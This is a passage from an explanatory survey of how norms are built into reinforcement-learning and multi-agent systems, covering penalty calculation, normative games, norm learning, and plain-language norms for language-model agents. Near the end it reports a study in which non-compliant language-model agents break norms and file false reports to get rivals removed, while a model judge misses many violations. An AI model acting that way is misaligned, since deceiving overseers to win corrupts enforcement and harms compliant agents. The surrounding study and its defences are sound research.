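| Conflict | Stay out of dangerous areas (ranked second) | 57.5 | It went around another dangerous area, although that route had fewer resources. |
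| Contrary-to-duty | Stay out of dangerous areas | 2.9 | It entered the first area, which it could not avoid, but not the second. |
| Contrary-to-duty | Hand over goods if attacked | 67.7 | It handed over its goods in the first area. |
| Norm change | Do not take wood | 88.1 | It left the first tree alone. |
| Norm change | Exception from step 15: wood is allowed if the merchant has none | −88.1 | It took wood from the second tree and none after that. |

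In the conflict case, the higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty because the program looks for the smallest penalties that work, and these depend on how strongly the reward encourages the agent to violate each norm. The merchant earns reward by selling at the market, so it already has a reason to go there. The ban on dangerous areas needs a large penalty to outweigh the extra resources on the richer route.

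A change to the worked example gives the same pattern. Let A be a trip to the market through one dangerous area, and let C be a more rewarding trip through two. B is staying at home, which violates only the market norm and now earns 0 instead of 8. A still needs r₂ > 7 to beat C, but it beats B if 5 − r₂ > −r₁, or r₁ > r₂ − 5. With r₂ just above 7, a penalty just above 2 is enough for the higher-ranked norm. The reward for the trip offsets most of the penalty for crossing the dangerous area, so the penalty for violating the market norm only has to exceed the remainder. When the merchant had to follow only the ban on dangerous areas, it circled near its home until the run ended.

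Penalties calculated this way suit only the rewards used to calculate them. If lower prices at the market reduced A's reward from 5 to 4 and C's from 12 to 10, a merchant with penalties of 2.2 and 7.1 would stay at home and violate the higher-ranked norm. The designer would have to solve the linear program again.

The penalty for entering a dangerous area also varies with the other norms, falling from 57.5 in the conflict case to 2.9 in the contrary-to-duty case. In the latter, the environment forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it could not wait at home. The merchant also had little reason to enter the second area, because it would then have had to give up its goods or incur the penalty of 67.7 for keeping them.

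In the norm-change case, the program switched on the permission during the run without retraining the merchant. It could do this because it stores separate Q-values for each norm and can multiply those of a suspended norm by zero. Suspending a norm may require solving the linear program again, but not recomputing the convex hull. However, each Q-value is calculated for an agent that follows a particular policy from the next step on, so if a change in the norms makes an entirely different route best, the program may not find it from the stored values.

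### The cost of exact penalties

Calculating the two penalties for the conflict case on a small map took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. Most of the computation goes into the convex hull. In the worst case, the hull contains every deterministic policy, and with four actions and 100 states there are 4¹⁰⁰ of these, more than 10⁶⁰. The automata multiply the number of states further. This calculation runs only once, before training, and the other penalties took far less computing power.

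Value iteration also needs the probabilities of moving between states, so whoever calculates the merchant's penalties must have a model, even though the merchant learns without one. That calculation also produces the value of the wanted policy, so a designer could often take the policy from it instead of training an agent to rediscover it.

A designer who wants a strict ranking can also avoid calculating penalties by using ranked learning, as in norm-guided reinforcement learning. In 2022, Neufeld found that this method and another multi-objective method produced the same optimal policy. Penalties are still useful for large environments, where the agent needs a neural network. Neufeld and colleagues returned to a single reward in 2026 because they knew of no standard deep reinforcement learning library that supported several objectives.

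### The car that never leaves the garage

The 2026 paper also questions whether a strict ranking is desirable. Suppose the highest-ranked norm for a self-driving car is to avoid collisions. Any journey carries some risk of a collision, which the car can eliminate by staying in the garage. Under a strict ranking it would therefore stay there, however small the risk and whatever its passengers want.

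Ranking collision avoidance strictly above completing a trip requires larger penalties for smaller risks. If a trip is worth 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the penalty for a collision must exceed one million to keep the car in the garage. If better brakes reduce the risk to one in a billion, the penalty must exceed one billion.

Changing the order doesn't help. If the duty to take passengers to their destination ranks first, the car will accept any number of collisions for a slightly better chance of arriving. A designer could instead set a limit on the probability of a collision, as with the drone and the playground. Below the limit, though, the car would have no reason to reduce the risk further.

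Under a strict ranking, the lower-ranked norms and the reward matter only when policies tie on the highest-ranked norm. When chance is involved, exact ties are rare because policies almost always differ at least slightly in their risk of violating that norm. This is less of a problem in the merchant's environment, where the merchant can usually comply with certainty or not at all.

### A softened ranking

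Neufeld and colleagues' reply is to let a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a small loss on a higher-ranked one. They give each norm a rank, starting from 1 for the least important, and two norms can share a rank. They then score a policy as follows:

score = (average reward ÷ highest possible reward) + Σ bʳᵃⁿᵏ · (1 − average violations ÷ most possible violations)

The sum covers all the norms, and the base, b, controls how strict the ranking is. With b = 10, the value Neufeld and colleagues used in their search, perfect compliance with a norm of rank 1 counts ten times as much as the highest possible reward, and perfect compliance with a norm of rank 2 counts a hundred times as much. As b approaches 1, all the norms and the reward count almost equally. Sherali and Soyster showed in 1983 that if b is large enough, such a weighted sum selects the same solution as a strict ranking,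 but Neufeld and colleagues deliberately choose a smaller value.

With one norm of rank 1 and at most one collision per trip, a car that stays in the garage scores b. A car that drives, with a probability p of colliding, scores 1 + b(1 − p) on average, so it leaves the garage if p is less than 1/b. With b = 10, the car would drive with almost a 10% chance of a collision, which no designer of a real car would accept. A limit of one in a million requires b = 1,000,000. This does give b a clear meaning, since 1/b is the risk that the designer will accept in return for the full reward.

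Dividing by the highest possible number of violations affects this limit. If a run could contain five collisions, each would count for only a fifth as much, and with b = 10 the car would accept an average of up to one collision every two runs. A designer has to account for this with any norm that an agent can violate many times.

### Finding penalties by search

The score identifies the policy the designer wants, but the agent still needs penalties to learn from. Neufeld and colleagues find these by search instead of computing the convex hull:

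1. Choose a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm.
2. Train five policies with these penalties and run each for 1,000 episodes.
3. Calculate the average score.
4. Use the scores so far to choose more promising penalties, and repeat for a total of 100 trials.

The search needs no model of the environment and works where the exact method would be infeasible, but it takes a lot of computation. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so 100 trials with five policies each would take around 2,500 core-hours.

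For this particular score, a designer could write down suitable penalties without a search. The score is a weighted sum of reward and violations, so multiplying it by the highest possible reward turns it into reward minus a fixed amount per violation. That amount is

rᵢ = bʳᵃⁿᵏ · (highest possible reward) ÷ (most possible violations of norm i).

In the worked example, if norm 1 has rank 2, norm 2 has rank 1 and the three policies contain the extreme values, b = 10 gives penalties of 1,200 and 60. These are far above the minimums of about 10 and 7, but they also select A. The formula assumes perfect training and no discounting. A search instead measures what trained agents do, and it can work with scores that are not weighted sums. But if such a score favours a policy that is not on the convex hull, no set of penalties will teach that policy to the agent.

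Neufeld and colleagues tested the search on the Travelling Merchant. As expected, it found different penalties from the exact convex hull method, which looks for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same policy with both. The search is therefore a practical substitute for the exact method in that environment, though finding a good policy doesn't guarantee that it is the best one.

The designer can also change b after the search, because the program can keep the reward and violation counts from every trial and recalculate the scores for another value without retraining. However, the search may have tried few penalties that suit the new value. In a Pac-Man test, a larger b only marginally improved compliance with the higher-ranked norm and made compliance with the lower-ranked one much worse. A designer can compare such results before deciding how strict the ranking should be.

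Tulcan (2026), in *Built to Behave*, develops another alternative, a value-based version of the ordered bolt. Norms may not cover every circumstance in which a violation would be justified, so this version treats them as arising from human values and permits a violation when those values justify it. In the orchard, for instance, a ban on entering the river might exist to protect the agents from drowning, and the same value would justify entering the river to rescue one of them. As in the revised BOID architecture, someone still has to decide which values matter most.

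## Shared norms among agents with different interests

The penalties in the last section were calculated for a single agent, with every other agent treated as part of its environment. Deciding whether to comply is harder when the other agents are also deciding. In the orchard, agent 1 may gain from respecting agent 2's plot only if agent 2 respects agent 1's in return. A norm for several agents is therefore likely to last only if each of them would comply when the others do.

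### Compliance as a move in a game

*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) represents a simulation as a diagram of states and transitions, and labels each transition with the agent that causes it. A normative system is any set of forbidden transitions that leaves at least one legal transition out of every state.

Each agent has a ranked list of goals, written in a temporal logic that can distinguish what happens in every possible future from what happens in at least one. An agent's utility is the rank of the highest goal that the system guarantees. Utilities only order outcomes for a single agent, so adding or comparing them across agents is meaningless.

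Before the simulation starts, each agent decides whether to comply with the norms. Complying removes its forbidden transitions from the diagram. The agent's payoff is the change in its utility compared with a system without norms.

In the paper's example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time, such as the orchard's only ladder. At each step, the holder either keeps it or hands it over. Each agent has a list of goals numbered from 0 to 8, and four of them matter here:

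| Rank | Goal |
|---|---|
| 4 | At every point, there is some possible future in which the agent gets the ladder. |
| 6 | At every point, the agent is certain to get the ladder sooner or later. |
| 7 | The same as 6, and the agent also has the option of keeping the ladder for good. |
| 8 | The agent always has the ladder. |

Without norms, both agents have a utility of 4, because whoever holds the ladder could keep it for ever. Now suppose a norm requires the holder to hand it over at every step. If both agents comply, they take turns and each has a utility of 6, a gain of 2. If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 always gets the ladder back and can then keep it. Agent 2 gains 3 and agent 1 gains nothing. The payoffs, with agent 1's first, are:

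| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 does not comply** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer taking turns to having no norm, which makes the norm "individually rational". But each does even better by breaking it while the other complies, so mutual compliance is not a Nash equilibrium. The other three outcomes are all equilibria, because an agent whose partner doesn't comply gets 0 whatever it does.

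Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm a Nash implementation if mutual compliance is an equilibrium. This requires only that no agent gains by breaking the norm, although they write that such a norm gives every agent a positive incentive to comply. With the utilities in the paper, the norm of taking turns fails this test, but some very unequal norms pass. Under one such norm, agent 1 must always hand over the ladder and agent 2 must never give it back. Agent 1's utility falls to 0, lower than with no norm, but it wouldn't gain by breaking the norm because agent 2 would still keep the ladder once it had it.

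### Searching for a norm that agents would keep

A program can quickly check whether a given norm is a Nash implementation. Deciding whether a system has such a norm is NP-complete even with two agents, and deciding whether an individually rational norm exists is NP-complete even with one agent. The proofs turn Boolean satisfiability into a norm design problem. For each variable in the formula, the norm must forbid one of two transitions, which sets the variable to true or false.

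These results describe the worst case. The ladder has only four transitions and nine possible normative systems, so a designer can check them all. With 30 transitions, there may be hundreds of millions of normative systems, and the designer could check only a few promising ones.

A new norm removes transitions from the system. This can't make an agent worse off if the best goal the system already guarantees for it is about every possible future, such as "the river never floods", because that goal stays true. If all of an agent's goals are about what remains possible, a new norm can't make the agent better off and may make it worse off.

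Listing forbidden transitions one at a time would be tedious in a large simulation. In *The Simple Normative Systems Language*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues let a designer instead write rules that disable certain actions under a given condition. In their traffic example, private cars may enter the priority lane only to let an ambulance pass. Normative systems can conflict in this model, as when two systems each leave every state with a legal exit but together forbid every exit from some state.

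### The agent that wants the norm kept

An agent may have no interest in complying with a norm while another agent wants it to comply. *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms* (Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos) therefore defines an obligation with a target, who must act, and a creditor, who wants the act done. In the orchard, agent 1 is the target of the cleaning norm, and agent 2 could be the creditor, since agent 2 gains four apples whenever agent 1 cleans. The norm expresses the creditor's preference. The target complies because of the consequences of a violation, or perhaps because it cares about the creditor, a possibility the paper leaves to later work.

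One example is a student who wants to keep a library book longer than the library allows. At first there are two equilibria, one in which the student returns the book on time and one in which the student doesn't. The library then obliges a finance office to fine late borrowers. Because the student wants to avoid a fine above all else, only the first equilibrium remains.

The example assumes that the finance office would impose the fine. But the office is also the target of an obligation, and on this account a target has no reason of its own to comply. The office would therefore need an enforcer too, as in the chain of enforcers that Grossi and colleagues described.

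### Norm-augmented Markov games

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoid this chain by giving each agent its own motive to comply. Their norm-augmented Markov game adds two things to an ordinary Markov game. Each agent has beliefs about which norms the others follow, and a cost Cᵢ(ν) for violating each norm ν. Agent i then maximises

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − Σ P(N | h) · Σ Cᵢ(ν) · ν(h)

where ν(h) is the verdict of 0 or 1 on the agent's history h, and P(N | h) is the probability the agent gives to N being the set of norms in force. The outer sum covers all the possible sets, and the inner sum covers the norms in each. The agent therefore subtracts the violation cost it expects. Suppose agent 2 is at the boundary, with a violation cost of 1, and believes in the plot norm with probability p. Stealing the apple is worth 1 − p, against 0.59 for walking to its own tree, so it should leave the apple alone once p exceeds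 0.41.

Norms come in two forms:

- *A prohibition is a pair* of an action and a forbidden result. For the plot norm, the action is moving to a cell, and the result is that the cell holds an apple and lies in another agent's territory.
- *An obligation is a triple* of a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For the cleaning norm, these are a cleaner facing a river that is too dirty, a cleaned river, and 20 steps.

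Maximising R′ᵢ exactly would mean considering every possible set of norms, so the agents simplify. Some follow a norm only if they are at least 95% sure of it. Others draw a set of norms at random according to their beliefs, follow it for a few steps and then draw again. These shortcuts can change an agent's behaviour. If agent 2 is 90% sure of the plot norm, the theft is worth only 0.1 under the formula, but an agent with the 95% threshold would ignore the norm and steal.

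### Two planning modes and a queue

The agents plan in two modes. In reward-oriented planning, an agent collects apples, subtracts a penalty for violating prohibitions and ignores all obligations. When an obligation's trigger becomes true, the agent switches to obligation-oriented planning, in which reaching the obligation's goal is worth 1 and apples are worth nothing. Actions and prohibition violations are still penalized in this mode.

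An active obligation therefore outranks any number of apples. Agent 1 goes to clean the river at once, even if it could pick apples for ten steps and still finish on time. But it doesn't prepare before an obligation becomes active, so when the river is 29% dirty, it may walk to the far end of its plot for one more apple.

The agents have no explicit method for settling norm conflicts. If an obligation clashes with a prohibition, the agent decides based on the costs. In the experiments, each violation of a prohibition has a cost of 1, so an agent that had to take ten forbidden steps in the water to clean the river would leave it dirty. If two obligations are active, the agent queues them and fulfils them in the order they were triggered.

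The queue can cause violations even when the norms don't conflict. Suppose the river passes 30% at step 0 and cleaning takes ten steps. At step 2 a crow lands in agent 1's plot, and agent 1 has five steps to chase it away. The agent finishes cleaning first and misses the deadline for the crow. If it had spent three steps chasing the crow and three walking back, it would have finished cleaning at step 16, within the limit of 20. When two duties do conflict, the queue puts the older one first, however unimportant it is.

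### Normative equilibrium

A normative equilibrium is a joint policy that satisfies three conditions:

1. No agent gains by departing from it alone.
2. Each agent expects to comply with the norms it believes in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time from then on, where ε is the rate of violations that the designer tolerates.
3. All the agents have the same beliefs about the norms.

If only the first two conditions hold, the equilibrium is "subjective", because the agents may believe in different norms. A set of norms is stable if the agents' shared beliefs converge on it.

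Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a designer can guarantee stability by making the violation costs high enough. In the orchard, agent 1 loses one apple overall each time it cleans, so a violation cost slightly above 1 would keep it cleaning. This explains how a norm can last among agents with different rewards, but only by adding a term to those rewards. Agents that cared only about apples would be in the same position as the agents in the ladder game. The definition also does not require the norms to benefit anyone.

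### Learning norms by watching

A newcomer has to discover which norms the others follow. It assumes that they all know and share the same norms, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each action it sees. It expects the others to choose each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, which favors actions with high Q-values.

Suppose agent 2 can either steal the apple at the boundary or walk to its own tree, and the newcomer sees it walk to the tree. If the plot norm is in force, the theft is worth 0 and the walk 0.59, so agent 2 would walk with a probability of 64%. If there is no such norm, the theft is worth 1 and the probability of walking is 40%. Seeing the walk therefore multiplies the newcomer's odds that the norm is in force by about 1.6. If the newcomer's belief starts at 5%, it rises to about 8% after one such observation and passes 95% after 13.

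To keep the calculation manageable, the newcomer updates its belief in each norm as if no other norm existed, so it misreads conflicts between norms. If agent 1 keeps cleaning the river while a crow sits in its plot, the newcomer counts this as evidence against the crow norm, although agent 1 may have reached the river duty first.

### Results in Melting Pot

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built their environment from parts of three games in Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent simulations. Three experienced agents already followed five norms (two prohibitions and three obligations). A fourth agent had to find these among 68 candidates, giving each an initial probability of 5%. Every condition had 13 runs, each lasting 300 steps in these tests.

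Precision is the share of the norms the learner accepted that were in force. Recall is the share of the norms in force that the learner accepted.

| Steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

By the end, the learner had found about four of the five norms but had also accepted roughly nine others. Some of these overlapped with real norms, such as a duty to clean at 40% dirt as well as at 30%. Others came from situations that never arose. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, nobody moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden.

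The learner made the opposite mistake with a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. The learner treated these failures as evidence that there was no duty, so its average belief in the norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps.

Earlier methods that learned from rewards and sanctions, without a model of the environment, needed millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian learner, because it began with a model of the environment and a list of norms that included the correct ones.

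With all five norms in force, the agents collected more total reward, and far fewer apple fields dried up. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the cleaning duties. The ban on picking where apples were sparse had little effect, perhaps because the agents gave up about as many apples as they saved. The total doesn't show whether every agent gained, and cleaning in the orchard can leave the cleaner worse off. Paying the cleaner would solve that problem, but that norm was the hardest for the learner to detect.

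### Norms that fade and norms that appear from nowhere

In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a newcomer with almost no belief in any norm replaced each one that died. Only three agents knew the norms at the start. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600.

Part of the reason is that a newcomer could learn a prohibition from all five other agents, but its own role's obligations only from the one other agent in that role. The agents also drew a new set of norms every ten steps, and abandoned an obligation if the new set left it out. If an agent believes in the cleaning norm with a probability of 0.9 and the job spans three draws, it finishes only 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it finishes 12.5% of the time. When a job is left unfinished, the other agents see less evidence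 of the norm, so they believe in it less and leave more jobs unfinished.

When three agents started without any norms, they still came to agree on some. Each agent tried out norms it half believed in, and the others took this as evidence for those norms. Many of these norms were useless. In 8 of the 13 runs, the agents came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, and in 6 they believed that nobody may move while facing east. The first could do harm, because it discourages a cleaner from walking to the river when the river most needs cleaning. A ban on taking apples from another agent's territory emerged in only 4 runs.

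Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the useless norms to the agents' built-in dislike of violations. Because of this dislike, an agent complies with any norm it believes in, even if the norm is useless, and its compliance then leads the other agents to believe in it too.

### Language models as newcomers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in the newcomer's position. A model joins a simulated community, such as a café, that has one hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. For instance, people may leave only by certain doors. The model has 200 steps to pursue its own task and work out the norm, and a red cross marks any agent that violates it. The model then does new tasks in which the shortest route always breaks the norm, and it succeeds only if it finishes without a violation.

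The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of these tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the norm. The models improved their beliefs mainly after being penalised themselves. They learned less from other agents' penalties and almost nothing from compliant behaviour, although compliant behaviour alone was enough evidence for the Bayesian learner.

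In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, and gave up the belief only after its own move was penalised. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on related tasks, which raised its success rate from 0% to at most 13.7% and hardly changed how much it learned from others. The models had a harder task than the Bayesian learner in one respect, because they were not given a list of candidate norms.

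### When agents favour different norms

The agents discussed so far had one set of norms to learn or reject. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that all want to cooperate but disagree about what cooperation requires.

Suppose that cleaning the river now takes both agents working together, and that they can clean either the north bend or the south bend. The north bend mainly waters agent 1's plot. The extra apples for each agent, with agent 1's first, are:

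| | Agent 2 goes north | Agent 2 goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes north** | 10, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 goes south** | 0, 0 | 5, 6 |

Under a norm of producing the most apples, both agents go north, where the total is 13 instead of 11. Under a norm of helping the worse-off agent, both go south, where the smaller share is 5 instead of 3. Under a third norm, which maximises the product of the two gains, they toss a coin that both can see. None of these norms favours an agent by name. But if one designer trains agent 1 to follow the first norm and another trains agent 2 to follow the second, the agents go to different bends and get nothing.

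Stastny and colleagues tested this with agents that had trained separately. In two games with a single obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated when they met. In two games like the one above, pairs that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different principles did much worse. In one game, some agents mistook the disagreement for cheating and punished partners that were following a fair norm.

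The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each agent has a set of principles it is willing to accept and starts by following one of them. If its partner seems to be following another acceptable principle, the agent chooses again at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the principles in its set. In the tests, cooperation failed only when the two agents' sets had no principle in common.

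This flexibility makes an agent exploitable. If agent 1 accepts both norms and agent 2 accepts only the one that favours the south bend, they will always go south. Agent 1 gets 5, which is better than 0 but worse than the 7.5 it could expect if both were flexible. Agent 2 gets 6 instead of 4.5. Each designer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the other builds a flexible one. If both build stubborn agents, neither agent gets any apples.

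The method also requires each agent to know the other's rewards, because otherwise it can't tell whether the other is following a different principle or just being selfish. A designer who controls the whole simulation can supply this information, but separate companies whose agents meet in a market would have reasons to hide it.

### Changing the rewards of every agent

A designer with control over all the agents' rewards can also try to remove the conflict of interests. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, give each agent the reward

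R₀ + w · Rₑ

where R₀ is its individual reward and w is a weight. The ethical reward, Rₑ, penalises prohibited acts and neglected duties, and it also pays for praiseworthy acts that no norm requires. They show how to find a weight that guarantees ethical behaviour in games where it is enough for some of the agents to help.

This method relies on exact learning and becomes impractical in large environments. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, replace it with a search:

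1. Train the agents to put the ethical reward strictly first, and record how much of it they earn.
2. Choose a weight halfway between 0 and an upper limit, and train the agents again on the combined reward.
3. If they earn nearly as much ethical reward as before, try a lower weight, and otherwise try a higher one. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

They look for a low weight because a high one makes the agents neglect their own tasks for little ethical benefit.

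The test was a gathering game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, in which five agents each need 40 apples to survive. An efficient agent succeeds in 85% of its attempts to pick an apple, and an inefficient one in 15%. Agents can put apples in a shared donation box or take them out. Giving away a surplus apple lowers an agent's individual reward by 1 and raises its ethical reward by 0.7. Taking an apple without needing it incurs an ethical penalty of 1, so an agent can't gain by donating an apple and taking it back.

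| | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weight found | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| Runs in which all survived, with ethical rewards | 100% | 98% |
| Runs in which all survived, without them | 10% | 66% |

Donating increases an agent's net reward when 0.7w exceeds 1, so the weight w must be above 1.43. Both weights are higher than this, perhaps because donating also takes time that an agent could use for picking. The efficient agents therefore cooperate because giving apples away increases their own reward. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes a similar effect in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle, where learning agents coordinated well with extra rewards for socially desirable behaviour, such as being predictable, but poorly with the task reward alone.

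Reward design has some of the same weaknesses as the norms in the ladder game. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues require only that at least one equilibrium of the new game is ethical, so others may not be. In their tests, agents that learned independently reached an ethical equilibrium, but the search took seven training runs for each version of the game.

The benefits were also uneven. In the version with four efficient agents, the inefficient agent's average individual return was −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the policy that put ethics strictly first. The efficient agents had learned to pick apples faster, which left fewer for the inefficient agent, though it still nearly always survived.

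A designer can build fairness directly into the agents' rewards. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how well its worst-off members do. Groups trained this way had higher total welfare, less inequality and a better outcome for the worst-off agent than groups of ordinary learning agents.

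## Norms in plain language for competing language-model agents

A designer can give a language-model agent a norm as an ordinary sentence, such as "Clean the river promptly when it gets too dirty", instead of a formula. The sentence goes into the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes its next action. A program checks for violations of a formal norm using labels such as "more than 30% dirty". When the norm is a sentence, designers often use a second language model as a judge to compare a record of the agent's behaviour with the text of the norm.

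Current models interpret simple norms well. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about everyday norms, such as queueing and not littering. The models answered eight questions about each story, including whether someone had violated the norm. Their answers matched the human ones 95% of the time on average. They did worst on stories in which someone punished bystanders for failing to punish a violator. But each story was about one familiar norm, and the norms for a simulation are often less clear.

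### How "must" changes a judgment

A judge also has to recognise which sentences state duties. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday sentences that express no obligation and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as obligations. The added words affected people less, raising the average human rating of such sentences from 1.90 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with a rise from 0.10 to 4.90 for GPT-4o. "Must" had the largest effect across the models and "have to" the smallest.

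The bias also makes GPT-4o miss real duties. In a set of sentences about such duties, it recognised only 6% of those without these words, but 99% of those with them. The judge may therefore read a designer's rule "agent 1 cleans the river when it is dirty" as a description. A designer who writes "you should try different trees" as advice may accidentally create a norm.

Part of the effect may come from asking the models whether a sentence was "deontic". A sentence with "must" arguably is, even if nobody has the duty it describes. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o rarely answered yes for everyday sentences, but several other models still answered yes. Giving the models four labelled examples and asking them to explain their reasoning lowered the average error on everyday sentences from 88% to 28%. In 110 stories about people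 who were unable to fulfil a duty, the added words had little effect on the models' answers about whether the duty still applied.

*The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that models use "must" at least as often as human writers do, but use "should" and "have to" less. Designers who have a model draft their norms should therefore check the wording.

### Three competitive simulations

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied what happens when agents with plain-language norms compete and can report one another. The set-up resembles a Markov game with n agents and T rounds, in which agent i receives an observation oᵢᵗ in round t. Its policy πᵢ is a language model that samples the action aᵢᵗ based on the agent's earlier observations and actions. The total reward is limited, so one agent's gain leaves less for the others.

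The norms, N = {n₁, …, n_k}, are sentences in every agent's prompt. A function V_N(τ) returns 1 if an agent's transcript τ violates any of them and 0 otherwise. The verdict is also binary in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's work, but here a language model, GPT-5 mini, gives it instead of an ordinary program.

| Environment | What an agent does each round | Reward | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
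| Social media marketing | Writes a post to promote its product | One point for each vote from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbot competition | Answers the same request as one rival | One point for winning a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use |
| Fishery | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | One point for each fish | The 1995 code of conduct for fisheries of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization |

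The marketing norms prohibit deception and discrimination, among other things. The chatbot norms prohibit helping with illegal acts and require accurate answers. The fishery norms call for sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

Half the agents in each population were compliant and half were not. To create the non-compliant agents, Ye and Steinhardt either fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three environments, or prompted it to win at all costs. The fine-tuned compliant agents had the same amount of extra training, but on good advice and secure code. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated every setting with eight random seeds.

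Agents may report each other, and their prompt makes every agent responsible for reporting violations. An agent that the system removes after a report earns nothing for the rest of the run.

### What the judge misses

GPT-5 mini reads an agent's last three rounds, including its written reasoning, and scores the latest round 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a score of 1 counts as a violation. To test GPT-5 mini's judgments, Ye and Steinhardt had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, judge the same agents with more detailed instructions. The two models agreed on 88.8% of agents in the marketing environment, 80.8% in the chatbot competition and 81.5% in the fishery.

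Most of the disagreements were violations that GPT-5 mini missed. In the fishery, the stronger model found 335 violators among 480 agents. GPT-5 mini identified 254 of them and flagged only eight others, so the reported violation rates are probably too low. However, two models from the same company may misread a norm in the same way, so their agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

Sometimes a plain-language norm doesn't make clear whether an agent has broken it. One fishery norm tells agents to fish in ways that keep the fish population healthy in the long term, but gives no number. The lake holds up to 3,000 fish, and the population grows fastest when the lake is half full, by 225 fish a round. With 20 agents, that is about 11 fish each. A formal norm could prohibit taking more than 11, but under the plain-language norm the judge must decide whether 15 is too many. Unlike the fixed limit,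 the plain-language norm still makes sense after the system has removed half the agents and 22 fish each would be sustainable, though the judge would have to calculate the new figure.

### False reports against rivals

In the simplest version of the reporting system, any report removes its target. The non-compliant agents violated the norms more often than the others and also filed false reports against rivals. The fine-tuned agents did so even though nothing in their training concerned reporting. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as non-compliant ones.

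The fine-tuned agents misused reports much less in the fishery than in marketing, and most of their fishery reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the rewards. In marketing, removing any rival frees its share of the votes, whether or not that rival follows the norms. In the fishery, an agent gains most by removing rivals that overfish, because removing one that takes 100 fish a round saves ten times as many fish as removing one that takes ten. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to report the overfishers.

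This holds only if agents respond to that incentive. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too, and the system removed most agents within three rounds. In all three environments, the rate of false reports stayed about the same however many agents took part.

### A reliability score with rising penalties

One improvement is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model for this, which is shown the target's actions but not its reasoning. The check makes removals more accurate, but an agent whose false report fails it loses nothing and can try again in the next round. Removing every agent whose report fails the check would punish an honest mistake as severely as a campaign of false reports.

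Their remedy is to keep a reliability score for each agent over the whole run:

ρ = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + 3 · (1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of the agent's reports that passed the check and f is the number that failed. The penalty rises with each failure:

| Failed reports | Score with no valid reports | Valid reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 6 |
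| 2 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 36 |

When an agent files a report, the system adds that agent's score to the target's suspicion total. Once the total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the target, and the system removes the target if the model finds a clear violation. The system then updates the scores of everyone who reported the target and resets the total. A new agent's report is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with one failed report needs support from another reporter or has to report the target again. The system never removes an agent for filing a failed report.

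The rising penalty stops agents from hiding false reports among true ones. If each failed report counted only as much as a valid one, an agent could file 100 false reports out of 300 and still have a score of 2/3. With rising penalties, it could file only nine. This assumes that the check is always right and that agents act alone. A group can still combine its scores. Seven reports from agents with three failures each are enough to trigger a check.

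### Fewer wrongful removals

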